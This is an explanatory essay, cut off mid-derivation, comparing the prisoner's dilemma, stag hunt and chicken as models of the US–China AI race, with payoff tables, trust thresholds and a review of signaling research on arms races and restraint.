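# Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt or chicken as models of the US–China AI contest

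## Three games and the choice to race or hold back

The United States and China lead the world in developing artificial intelligence (AI). Politicians, executives and scholars often explain their rivalry with a two-player game from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In the game, each country either races, pushing towards the most advanced AI at full speed, or holds back. They disagree over whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or chicken. The three games differ only in how each side ranks the four possible outcomes, but they lead to very different advice. In a stag hunt, the two governments need to convince each other that they mean to hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, convincing each other achieves nothing, and in chicken, a government known for restraint gives its rival a reason to press on.

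Most public argument starts from the simpler claim that if one side stops, the other won't. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, told reporters in September 2026 that there could be no moratorium on AI development because "we will lose our edge to China", according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). In a 6 December post quoted in AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote that the American industry should pause only as part of a global move that included China. He said the chance of China joining was "very low", but that "we should try". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls the problem "the classic prisoner's dilemma". A joint slowdown might make AI safer,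 but a laboratory or country that slowed down alone could lose out to its rivals.

### What the popular argument leaves out

Game theorists use four letters for one side's payoffs:

- T, the temptation payoff, for racing while the rival holds back
- R, the reward, when both hold back
- P, the punishment, when both race
- S, the sucker's payoff, for holding back while the rival races

Johnson's remark implies that if China is going to race anyway, the United States does better to race too, so P > S. Amodei also holds that a pause by both countries would be better than the present race, so R > P. The Axios description contains only these two rankings.

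None of the three compares T with R. That comparison depends on what Washington would do if it knew for certain that China had stopped. If it would use the chance to pull ahead, T is higher than R and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it would stop too, R is higher than T, the game is a stag hunt, and the Axios label is wrong.

### The three games, cell by cell

The numbers in the tables below rank the outcomes for each side, with higher numbers better. The first number in each cell is the American payoff and the second is the Chinese payoff. A cell is a Nash equilibrium if neither side would gain by changing only its own choice.

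The prisoner's dilemma takes its name from a story about two suspects. If both keep quiet, both get light sentences. If only one talks, that one goes free and the other gets a very heavy sentence. If both talk, both get moderate sentences. In the AI version, a country gets 4 if it races while the other holds back (T), 3 if both hold back (R), 2 if both race (P), and 0 if it holds back while the other races (S).

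| Prisoner's dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. If its rival holds back, it gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If its rival races, it gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. This makes racing a dominant strategy, and mutual racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which neither country could gain by changing its choice alone. Both countries therefore race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back.

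The stag hunt comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. If one runs after a rabbit, he gets a small meal and the others go hungry. Here T, R, P and S are 3, 4, 2 and 0, which is the previous table with the values of T and R swapped.

| Stag hunt | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **US races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

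In a stag hunt, if both countries hold back, each gets 4 and would get only 3 by switching to racing, so neither switches. If both race, each gets 2 and would get 0 by stopping alone, so neither stops. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both equilibria. If only one holds back, both would gain by changing course, since the country holding back would go from 0 to 2 by racing and the other would go from 3 to 4 by holding back. Both countries prefer mutual restraint, but each will hold back only if it is confident enough that the other will too. How confident it has to be depends on the sizes of the payoffs as well as their order.

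People often describe a stag hunt and call it a prisoner's dilemma. Lecture slides from an MIT OpenCourseWare course on international relations present the Cold War arms build-up as a prisoner's dilemma, on the grounds that neither superpower could be sure the other was not building weapons. But in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, each side would build weapons even if it were sure the other was not. In June 2026 Anthropic called for a coordinated pause mechanism and, according to DigiconAsia, conceded that even well-intentioned restraint could break down if one side feared falling behind. That fits a stag hunt at least as well as a prisoner's dilemma, since in a stag hunt a side abandons cooperation only if it fears the other will.

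In chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and the one who swerves loses face. If neither swerves, they crash, which is worse for both than losing face. A driver gets 4 (T) for driving on while the other swerves, 3 (R) if both swerve, 2 (S) for swerving alone and 0 (P) if they crash.

| Chicken | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |

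Neither mutual restraint nor mutual racing lasts, because either country could move from 3 to 4 by racing when both hold back, or from 0 to 2 by giving way when both race. The outcomes in which one country races and the other gives way do last. The country that gave way would drop from 2 to 0 by racing, and the country that raced would drop from 4 to 3 by holding back. So chicken has two equilibria with one winner each, and the countries disagree about which they want. For AI, this would require a government to think that a rival alone at the front is bad, but less bad than both countries rushing there together, a ranking that Johnson rejects.

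Deadlock and harmony complete the set of games. In deadlock, racing is dominant, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but both sides also prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint (T, R, P and S might be 4, 2, 3 and 0), so neither would gain from an agreement to hold back. In harmony, each side does better by holding back whatever its rival does (the payoffs might be 2, 4, 0 and 3), so they don't need an agreement.

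| Game | Payoffs | If the rival holds back | If the rival races | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | race | race | both race |
| Stag hunt | R highest, P > S | hold back | race | both hold back, or both race |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | race | hold back | one races, the other holds back |
| Deadlock | T > R, P > S, P > R | race | race | both race |
| Harmony | R > T, S > P | hold back | hold back | both hold back |

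Oye's 1985 essay *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* treats the order of payoffs as fundamental to cooperation between states, which have no authority above them to enforce promises. Cooperation is both worth having and in doubt only in the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and chicken, and Oye judged it least likely in the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, temptation and fear both push players towards defection, which here means racing. In the stag hunt, a shared preference for the stag encourages cooperation, and in chicken the prospect of a crash does.

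Oye also cites political scientist Harrison Wagner's warning that analysts who see a conflict should consider deadlock before asking why two states missed a common interest. Deadlock takes only one reluctant side, because if either Washington or Beijing prefers mutual racing to mutual restraint, no agreement to hold back can benefit both. The warning matters for AI because two countries racing look much the same from outside whether they are in a deadlock, a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt in which cooperation has failed.

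### The security dilemma

The political scientist Robert Jervis had brought these games to the study of war and arms a few years earlier. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) started from the dilemma of the title, which is that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Bars on a house's windows threaten nobody, but Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy able to do that threatened every state with a coast, overseas trade or colonies, whatever the British intended.

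In a paper on how the contest might look in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and should not squander their advantage in compute, the processing power needed to build advanced models. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, cites Chinese experts who think that the Americans calling for a slowdown and the Americans opposing one both want to contain China. A state newspaper has its own reasons for printing this, but the article shows how even a proposal for restraint can look like a bid for advantage to the other side. Scholars use the term "perceptual dilemma" for a situation in which both sides would most like mutual restraint, but each wrongly believes that the other would most like to arm alone.

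Jervis gives an early example of this kind of reasoning, a 1903 British army memorandum on whether to extend a railway towards the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain alone built, it would gain. If Russia alone built, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, they would spend a good deal of money and end up where they started. The memorandum therefore favoured building. It never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build, and Jervis remarks that this omission strongly biased the analysis. Johnson's case against a moratorium also leaves out the possibility that both sides hold back.

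Jervis argued that cooperation becomes likelier if R or S rises, if T or P falls, or if each side comes to expect more cooperation from the other. He gave S the most weight because he thought that the fear of a rival exploiting one's restraint drives the security dilemma more than anything else. A state that could survive such a betrayal can wait and see what the rival does. Before the United States built the hydrogen bomb, Americans were in effect arguing about the size of S. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country had enough of a margin to be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead for a while, while supporters thought that catastrophe was "all but certain" if the Soviets got the bomb first.

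T falls when a state cannot turn a lead into political gains, or does not much value those gains. P falls when arms races and wars become more damaging. This gives both sides more reason to avoid them, but only up to a point. Once mutual defection is the worst outcome, the game becomes chicken, and each side has an incentive to look committed, irrational or unreachable so that the other will back down.

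Changing a single payoff in the prisoner's dilemma table can turn it into either of the other games. Lowering T from 4 to between 2 and 3 produces a stag hunt, and lowering P from 2 to below 0 while leaving T at 4 produces chicken. Jervis lists both changes as favourable to cooperation, but a government in a stag hunt should reassure its rival, whereas in chicken reassurance invites the rival to race.

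A different approach is to change what each side expects the other to do. Jervis recommends inspection, and splitting one large bargain into many small ones so that each side can check on the other at every step and loses little if the other cheats. These measures help when each side would cooperate if it expected the other to, as in a stag hunt and sometimes in a prisoner's dilemma that the same players repeat indefinitely. They are not enough in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, but there each side would accept a deal that simultaneously removed both sides' ability to defect.

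Jervis did not think reassurance was always wise. British leaders in the 1930s, with the origins of the First World War in mind, treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances and adopted a policy that would have suited a merely insecure Germany.

### What counts as holding back

"Holding back", treated so far as a single choice, covers at least four policies in the AI debate, and their payoffs differ.

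The most drastic way to hold back is a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at most or all cognitive work. A country that kept to the ban while its rival broke it could lose a great deal, so S, the payoff for holding back alone, is very low. Whether T, the payoff for racing alone, is high depends on whether the country that broke the ban could control what it built. People who disagree about that can model the same ban as different games.

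A pause is more limited, and its advocates usually attach conditions. Fudan University, in Shanghai, describes one proposal as a synchronised suspension by frontier laboratories in several countries, subject to effective verification, and notes that a pause by one laboratory would accomplish much less. If both countries stop together and each can check on the other, neither can race while the other holds back. That leaves only mutual restraint (R) and mutual racing (P), so the proposal is not quite a move in any of the tables. Governments would accept it in all three games, because each game ranks R above P. The difficulty is verification. According to DigiconAsia, Anthropic admitted in its June statement that a company or country can hide the training of an advanced model much more easily than large-scale military infrastructure.

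Others want to slow development without stopping it. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a 2026 petition, "Pacing the Frontier", which according to Axios urged Washington to back an international framework that could slow AI development. Before the two governments' September talks, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, proposed that they begin discussing how to moderate the speed. A country that slowed by a tenth while its rival did not would lose much less than one that stopped, so S is closer to P. But a rival that cheated by a tenth would be harder to detect.

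Finally, the two countries could adopt shared safety rules. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that they can still make the race safer. A country that stops its models from escaping its laboratories gains even if its rival takes no precautions, so for precautions of that sort the game may be harmony. But a rule that delays each new model by six months looks much more like a pause. Someone who is thinking of a pause and calls the contest a prisoner's dilemma need not disagree with someone who thinks cooperation on safety is easy.

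### The players and where they stand

The simple games treat each country as a single player with one ranking of outcomes. In practice, many companies build the AI models. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading frontier labs in the United States and a changing group of dozens in China. Axios applies the prisoner's dilemma to laboratories as well as countries, but Oye's essay gives a reason to analyze the two separately, since cooperation gets harder as the number of players grows. A government can in principle hold its own companies to an agreement, though Johnson would leave them to regulate themselves.

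The two countries may also rank the outcomes differently. In *China's Not the Problem. We Are* (2026), an episode of the New York Times podcast Interesting Times, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution finds it hard to call the contest a race because the two countries have such different goals for AI. If he is right, one might have the preferences of a stag hunt while the other has those of a prisoner's dilemma. Both would then race, the second because racing is its dominant strategy and the first because it can see that the second will race.

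The United States is ahead, by a margin that depends on the measure. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into a single index of ability, found that every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. Ahmed (2026) warned in late November that the lag could reach nine months, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

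The gap looks smaller in test scores. The best American and Chinese models were 2.7 percent apart in Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, as summarised by Caixin Global (2026), and around 3 percent apart in October, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in the state newspaper China Daily. These figures are consistent with the estimates in months, since a few points on a test can take months to gain. The gap can also be larger on some tasks than on average. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers set the Chinese model Kimi K3 a simulated attack on a company network. It completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

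Whether seven or eight months is a lot depends on what a lead is worth. If the country behind can catch up later without lasting harm, S is not much worse than P, and a government could risk holding back for a while to see whether its rival does the same. If a few months at the right moment would decide the contest permanently, the hydrogen bomb supporters' argument is the stronger one here too. In *The Race to What?*, a reply to Amodei, Bauschard (2026) asks what it means to lead in AI, including on which capabilities, by how much and for how long. Estimating T or S requires answers to these questions.

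## What a wrong belief about the rival costs in each game

Even a government that knows its own payoffs exactly must guess what its rival will do. The harm from a wrong guess depends on the game.

### How sure a country has to be

Let q be the probability, as one government sees it, that the rival will hold back. If the government holds back too, its expected payoff (the average of the possible payoffs, weighted by their chances) is qR + (1 − q)S. If it races, its expected payoff is qT + (1 − q)P. Holding back is the better choice when

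q(R − T) > (1 − q)(P − S).

The left side is what the government gains by holding back alongside a restrained rival, times the chance that the rival is restrained. The right side is what it loses by holding back against a rival that races, times the chance that the rival races.

In a stag hunt both R − T and P − S are positive, and solving for q gives the confidence threshold, the lowest probability at which holding back is the best choice:

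q* = (P − S) / [(P − S) + (R − T)]

With the stag hunt payoffs used earlier (T, R, P and S are 3, 4, 2 and 0), P − S is 2 and R − T is 1, so q* is 2/3. A government that is 60 percent sure its rival will hold back expects a payoff of 2.4 from holding back and 2.6 from racing. It will race, even though its favorite outcome is for both countries to hold back and it thinks its rival probably will.

Other payoffs in the same order give very different thresholds. If falling behind is a disaster, with S at −8 instead of 0, the threshold rises to 10/11, or about 91 percent. If a country that holds back alone loses little, with S at 1.5, the threshold falls to one third. The threshold also rises as racing alone becomes more tempting. With S back at 0 and T at 3.9, just under R, the game is still a stag hunt, but a government would have to be about 95 percent sure that its rival would hold back. Two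 officials could therefore agree that the AI contest is a stag hunt, agree about how likely China is to hold back, and still disagree about what the United States should do.

In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, R − T is negative, so no value of q satisfies the inequality. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, racing beats holding back by 2 − q. This advantage falls from 2 when the government is certain its rival will race to 1 when it is certain its rival will hold back.

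In chicken, P − S is also negative, which reverses the condition. With payoffs of 4, 3, 0 and 2, holding back is worth 2 + q and racing is worth 4q, so a government should hold back only if q, the chance that its rival holds back, is below 2/3. The stag hunt's threshold is also 2/3, but this is a coincidence. Amodei thinks the chance of China joining a pause is "very low". If China is also very unlikely to hold back, the United States should race in a stag hunt but hold back in chicken.

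### What each mistake costs

A government can mistakenly believe that its rival is racing or that its rival is showing restraint. The table shows the result of acting on each mistake, using the same payoffs as before.

| Game | Rival holds back, but the government expected it to race | Rival races, but the government expected it to hold back | What improves the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | races, and gets 3 instead of 4 | holds back, and gets 0 instead of 2 | credible information |
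| Prisoner's dilemma | races, and loses nothing by the mistake | races, and loses nothing by the mistake | changed payoffs or enforcement |
| Chicken | holds back, and gets 3 instead of 4 | races, and gets 0 instead of 2 | credible commitment |

In the stag hunt row, a government loses 2 if it wrongly trusts its rival and 1 if it wrongly suspects it, so the threshold for trust is odds of two to one that the rival will hold back. But the table understates the damage that suspicion can do. If the rival sees that the government is about to race, it will race too, and each gets 2 when both could have had 4. The government's mistake then becomes very hard to discover, because the rival is racing, as the government had predicted. Information could prevent this if the rival had a way to show that it would hold back and the government had reason to believe it.

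In the prisoner's dilemma, the harmful mistake is to misjudge the game. A government that wrongly thinks its rival has stag hunt preferences may hold back to build trust and get 0 when the rival races. Changing the payoffs would help. Suppose an agreement imposes a penalty of 1.5 on any country that races, whatever the other does. T falls from 4 to 2.5 and P from 2 to 0.5, which turns the game into a stag hunt with a threshold of one half. Each country would still need to trust that its rival was more than 50% likely to hold back. With a penalty above 2, neither would need that trust, because holding back would be best whatever the rival did.

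Fear has the opposite effect in chicken, where a government that wrongly expects its rival to race becomes cautious. The rival then does better than if the government had judged it correctly (3 instead of 2). If the government wrongly expects its rival to give way, it races too, and both get their worst outcome. Each side therefore wants to look committed to racing, but saying so is weak evidence because both have a reason to say it. A commitment that a country visibly can't reverse is more convincing, but it is dangerous if both sides make one at once.

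In a stag hunt the two countries lack only confidence in each other, so it seems the easiest of the three games to fix on this comparison. Decades of research in political science and economics on how states might acquire that confidence are less encouraging.

### Reassurance at a price

Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) examines how states could build trust through costly signals, which are actions that a state with bad intentions would be unwilling to copy. Trustworthy states can reassure each other this way if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

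*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) gives numerical payoffs for a later, two-round version of Kydd's model. A benign state has stag hunt preferences (T = 1, R = 2, P = 0, S = −1), and a hostile state has prisoner's dilemma preferences (T = 2, R = 1, P = 0, S = −1). Each state knows its own type but not the other's, and trust is the probability it puts on the other being benign. The stakes in the first round are a fraction of those in the second, and each state sees what the other did before choosing again.

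Suppose trust is only 20 percent. In a single round, a benign state would need at least 50 percent to show restraint, so everyone would race. With two rounds, the outcome depends on how much is at stake in the first round. The table gives each state's expected total payoff, assuming both sides take restraint in that round as proof of good intentions.

| First-round stakes, as a share of the second | Benign state holds back first | Benign state races first | Hostile state holds back first | Hostile state races first |
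|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| 50 percent | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 100 percent | 0.00 | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.40 |

If the first round is worth 10 percent of the second, both types do better by holding back first. The hostile state gives up a small gain now for the chance to exploit a trusting rival later, so its restraint doesn't reveal its type. At 100 percent, even the benign state won't risk holding back. At 50 percent, the benign state holds back and the hostile state races, because it won't pass up what it could seize in the first round. Each side then learns the other's type, and two benign states cooperate in the second round. With these payoffs and this level of trust, the same happens whenever the first round is worth between 40 and 67 percent of the second.

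Offensive realists, who hold that states can never be sure of one another's intentions and must assume the worst, doubt that such a middle range exists in practice. They argue that if a signal is safe enough for a frightened state to send, a hostile state loses little by faking it. Kydd replied in a 2005 book that genuine security seekers can always find a suitable signal, "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with", though they have to start with smaller signals when they trust each other less.

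That reply depends on what the hostile state stands to win. In the numbers above, its best outcome is worth 2 to it, the same as mutual restraint is worth to a benign state. If that outcome were worth 10 in both rounds and nothing else changed, the hostile state would fake restraint unless the first round was worth at least 77 percent of the second, while the benign state still wouldn't risk more than 67 percent. No first step would then separate them. The condition in Kydd's earlier paper would fail because the hostile state would be more willing than the benign one to take a risk.

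This is a serious problem for AI if the leader in the race could end up dominating everyone else. A government that hoped to dominate could accept a good deal of restraint first, so easy steps such as publishing safety tests would not show that a government was benign. Forgoing large training runs for a year might, but a benign government could find it too dangerous to go first. Reassurance is easier when the prize is smaller, although participants in Yoder and Haynes's laboratory experiment cooperated less often than the model predicts.

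### When talk is enough

Promising restraint is easier than any of these steps, but a country planning to race would make the same promise, even in a stag hunt, where both countries do best if both hold back. With stag hunt payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, a country that races gets 3 if its rival believes the promise and holds back, but only 2 if the rival races too. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point in 1990.

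Baliga and Sjöström (2004) showed in *Arms Races and Negotiations* that talk can still prevent an arms race, though indirectly. In their model, two countries decide at the same time whether to build a new weapon. Neither knows the other's cost of building, which may be political or moral as well as financial. If only one builds, it gains a small advantage, and the other suffers a loss larger than any country's cost of building.

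Most countries in the model have stag hunt preferences. A few hardliners, for whom building costs less than the advantage of building alone, will build whatever happens. Even if hardliners are very rare, fear of them can make everyone build.

Suppose the cost of building is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10, the advantage from building alone is 0.1, and the loss from being caught without the weapon is 20. Only 1 percent of possible rivals are hardliners. But a 1 percent chance of losing 20 is enough to make a country build if its cost is below about 0.3, and 3 percent of possible rivals have costs that low. A 3 percent chance of facing a builder then leads every country with a cost below about 0.7 to build, which is 7 percent. Repeating the reasoning raises the share to 15 percent, then 31, then 62, and then 100. This can happen before any country has built anything, because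 each can work through the same reasoning and conclude that its rival will build.

Baliga and Sjöström's exact condition for the chain to reach everyone is that F(c) × d is at least c for every possible cost c, where F(c) is the share of possible rivals whose cost is c or less and d is the loss from being without the weapon. If countries with low costs are rare enough, the condition fails and the fear can die out before it reaches the peaceful majority.

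Where the condition holds, talk can break the chain. Suppose that before choosing, each country calls itself a hawk or a dove. The natural arrangement, in which tougher countries say "hawk" and gentler ones say "dove", fails because a hawkish announcement would prompt the other side to arm. The toughest countries would therefore rather pass for doves, and Baliga and Sjöström prove that an arms race would be certain.

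The arrangement that works divides countries into three groups. Normal countries, which are nearly all countries when hardliners are rare, say "dove" and mean it. Very tough countries, including the hardliners, also say "dove", because they want the other side to stay unarmed. Fairly tough countries say "hawk". If both countries say "hawk", neither builds. If one says "hawk" and the other "dove", both build. If both say "dove", only very tough countries build.

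A fairly tough country can call itself a hawk and then hold back because it cares most about matching what its rival does, and saying "hawk" removes any doubt about what will follow. By identifying themselves, these countries also break the chain in which they arm out of fear of the hardliners and so frighten everyone else. A normal country that hears "dove" now knows it faces either another normal country or one of a very small number of impostors, and it accepts the risk. As the advantage from building alone shrinks, the chance of an arms race falls from certainty to almost zero.

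Baliga and Sjöström show that talk can prevent an otherwise certain arms race only by leaving peaceful countries open to occasional exploitation, because hardliners will pose as peaceful rather than identify themselves. They give two British examples. Winston Churchill proposed a pause in battleship building for 1913, and Germany refused. In 1935 Britain tried much the same approach and got an agreement limiting the German fleet to 35 percent of the size of its own, which Hitler had no intention of keeping.

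Their result holds only if hardliners are rare, which in the model means that the advantage from building alone must be small. Baliga and Sjöström say that talk is no use in a prisoner's dilemma, and that their result doesn't apply to decisions about starting a war if the side that strikes first expects a large advantage. For AI, the comparable advantage is how much better it is to reach the most advanced AI first than second. If both governments think it is small, talks alone might stop a race. If either thinks it is enormous, they probably won't. Even when hardliners are rare, the model has another equilibrium in which each side ignores what the other says.

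### How a slight doubt spreads

In Baliga and Sjöström's model, the countries are unsure about each other's motives. Washington and Beijing may also be unsure about facts that affect them both, such as whether a lead of a few months in AI would be decisive. If it would, the game could be a prisoner's dilemma even if neither government wants to dominate anyone, and if it wouldn't, the game could be a stag hunt.

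Acharya and Ramsay (2013) studied this kind of doubt in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, specifically doubt about whether military technology favours attack or defence. They found that a very small amount of doubt can rule out cooperation completely, even between countries that are both certain they are in a stag hunt.

In this example, a gauge reading above zero means the game is a stag hunt, and any other reading means it is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country estimates the reading separately, and the two estimates can differ by up to 3 points. A country whose estimate is 10 thinks its rival's estimate is equally likely to be anywhere between 7 and 13. The stag hunt payoffs are again 3, 4, 2 and 0, so a country holds back only if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will too.

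1. A country with an estimate below −3 is certain that the game is a prisoner's dilemma, so it races.
2. A country with an estimate between −3 and −2 thinks there is more than a one-third chance that its rival's estimate is below −3. It can't be two-thirds sure of its rival, so it races too.
3. Now every country with an estimate below −2 races. By the same reasoning, a country with an estimate between −2 and −1 isn't sure enough that its rival's is above −2, and it also races.
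4. Each further step raises the cut-off by another point, to 0, then 1, then 2, and so on without end.

A country with an estimate of 100 is certain that the game is a stag hunt. It is also certain that its rival is certain of this, and so on through more than thirty layers. It still races, because the layers of certainty are finite and the chain of doubt reaches its estimate after about a hundred steps. More accurate estimates don't help. If the two countries' estimates could differ by only 0.03 points, each step would be a hundred times smaller, but the chain would still reach every estimate, however high.

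The chain keeps going because the confidence threshold is above one half. Whatever its own estimate, a country thinks there is a one-half chance that its rival's is lower. If it expects every country with a lower estimate to race, it can be at most half sure that its rival will hold back, and it needs to be two-thirds sure before it holds back itself. With a threshold below one half, being half sure would be enough. Acharya and Ramsay give an example with a threshold of one third in which countries with favourable enough estimates do hold back.

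In the example that opened this section, raising S from 0 to 1.5 lowered the threshold from two thirds to one third. Anything that raises S by making it less dangerous to be the only country holding back, such as a comfortable lead or a chance to catch up later, can therefore both reduce the trust a government needs and prevent the doubt from spreading.

Acharya and Ramsay also let the countries talk. If only one can speak, and it has a limited number of possible messages, both still race, including with the payoffs used here. If both can speak and each has two possible messages, Acharya and Ramsay's proof that talk fails applies only when mutual restraint is very slightly better than racing alone. With P − S at 2, the proof requires R − T to be below 2/7, but here it is 1. It is therefore an open question whether exchanging promises would rescue cooperation with these payoffs.

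Talk works better in Baliga and Sjöström's model than in Acharya and Ramsay's because only in the former do countries differ in how much they care about matching their rival. This difference gives some of them a reason to identify themselves as hawks.

No cabinet reasons through a hundred layers of belief. Acharya and Ramsay offer the regress as a metaphor for leaders' fears about how their counterparts see them. They also warn against reading their result as a general endorsement of offensive realism, because they don't say when real situations meet their assumptions. Their result doesn't refute Kydd's argument, because they studied only cheap talk and suspect that costly signals would often work.

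### Promises about an advantage not yet won

In Kydd's model, states of roughly equal strength send the costly signals. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examined a harder case, in which the United States is about to gain an AI lead large enough to overwhelm any rival. China might attack first to prevent this. Patell and Guest asked how the United States could convince China that it would not use its lead to threaten China's survival.

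"Restraint" here means building the most advanced AI and then not using it against others, so a country could promise restraint and still race. The promise still affects the choice between racing and holding back. If China believed it, holding back alone would be less frightening, which would raise China's S and lower its confidence threshold.

In the model, the United States is either restrained or aggressive, and China doesn't know which. The United States gives something up to send a signal. China then decides whether to start a preventive war, which would hurt both sides. If it doesn't, the United States gains the advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. Only an aggressive United States benefits from exploiting it. China would be worse off being exploited than fighting a war.

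Patell and Guest compare four kinds of costly signal, which differ in when the state pays and whether its later conduct changes the bill.

| Signal | When the state pays | Example | Can it make an aggressive state behave? | Can it separate a restrained state from an aggressive one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | later, and only if it breaks its promise | a public pledge that would be embarrassing to break | yes, if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from exploitation | only if the aggressive state prefers an early war to leaving its advantage unused |
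| Sunk costs | now, whatever it does later | money spent on a demonstration of goodwill | no | never |
| Instalment costs | later, whatever it does | the upkeep of a foreign base | no | never |
| Reducible costs | now, with a refund if it keeps its promise | assets held by a third party | yes, on the same condition as tied hands | only on the same condition as tied hands |

Sunk costs fail to signal restraint because an aggressive state would accept larger ones than a restrained state would. Suppose that each side would lose 30 in a war and that an aggressive United States would gain 100 by exploiting its advantage. A restrained United States would accept a sunk cost of up to 30 to avoid the war. An aggressive one would accept up to 130, because it also wants to keep its chance at the 100. Any sunk cost large enough to deter the aggressive state would therefore also deter the restrained one.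 Instalment costs have the same flaw, since the state owes them however it behaves.

With tied hands, an aggressive United States makes the promise and keeps it if the penalty for breaking it is at least 100. China still can't tell which type it is facing, but it no longer needs to know. The signal would separate the two types only if the aggressive state preferred an immediate war to making the promise. That requires a penalty of at least 130, and the aggressive state must also consider leaving its advantage unused at least as bad as the war, perhaps because China might catch up.

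In Patell and Guest's model, the signals that work mostly do so by changing what the United States would gain from bad behaviour, which is the remedy for a prisoner's dilemma. They provide information about its intentions, the proposed remedy for a stag hunt, only in a special case.

Penalties on that scale are hard to find. A state that could dominate the world might not care about its reputation abroad, and American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China. Patell and Guest think reducible costs are more promising because they don't depend on anyone's disapproval. The United States could, for example, keep a large stock of AI chips in another country and use them remotely. The host could then seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its word. But a stock that looks valuable today might be trivial to a country with powerful AI, and that country might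 be able to take the chips back by force.

They also consider making exploitation impossible, for instance by building AI systems that would refuse to help with it. China would then not need to trust American intentions. But nobody yet knows how to make AI systems refuse reliably, and China would have to verify both that the known systems would refuse and that the United States had no secret ones.

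Governments can also change their minds. A president may sincerely make a promise that the next one breaks, or may be more tempted to break it once they actually have the power. In the model, China attacks if the chance of such a change is greater than the harm from war divided by the harm from being exploited. For example, if exploitation would be ten times as bad as war, China attacks when the chance is above 10 percent.

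Patell and Guest are more hopeful about realistic conditions, in which China would be unsure whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States is about to get it, and whether Washington would use it. If China put the probability of each at 50 percent, given the ones before it, the probability of all three would be 12.5 percent, which is above the 10 percent at which war becomes worthwhile. A penalty that would deter only some of the possible American governments could lower the third probability to 30 percent and the probability of all three to 7.5 percent, and China would then do better to stay at peace.

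## One-shot models: when the race is a prisoner's dilemma and when a stag hunt

The tables so far have used round numbers chosen only to rank the four outcomes. Since 2024 several researchers have tried to derive the payoffs from the value of reaching the most advanced AI first, the head start a country gains by cutting corners, and the damage if that AI escapes control. In the simplest of their models, each government chooses once, without seeing the other's choice. Although the papers' titles name different games, these models mostly give a prisoner's dilemma when the danger is small compared with the gain from speed, and a stag hunt when it is larger.

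### What speed wins and what it costs

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) built a very simple version for RAND, an American research organisation, in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can replace people in most or all economic and military tasks. Each country either develops AGI at a baseline pace or accelerates and puts less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one country develops AGI first and receives A. The other receives B, the value of adopting AGI after its rival has invented it.

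If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country still wins with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared harm c, which represents AI escaping control, its misuse to build weapons, or a great-power war.

The table gives one country's expected payoffs, where "racing" means choosing the accelerated pace. The formulas are RAND's, and the example numbers use A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3.

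| Outcome | Expected payoff | If c = 10 | If c = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T: races alone | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 66 | 51 |
| R: both hold back | 0.5A + 0.5B | 60 | 60 |
| P: both race | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 50 | 35 |
| S: holds back alone | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 34 | 19 |

A country that races against a restrained rival raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. That is a gain of 0.5 − x, and being first rather than second is worth A − B, so speed wins (0.5 − x)(A − B) on average. It costs c. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma if

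(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

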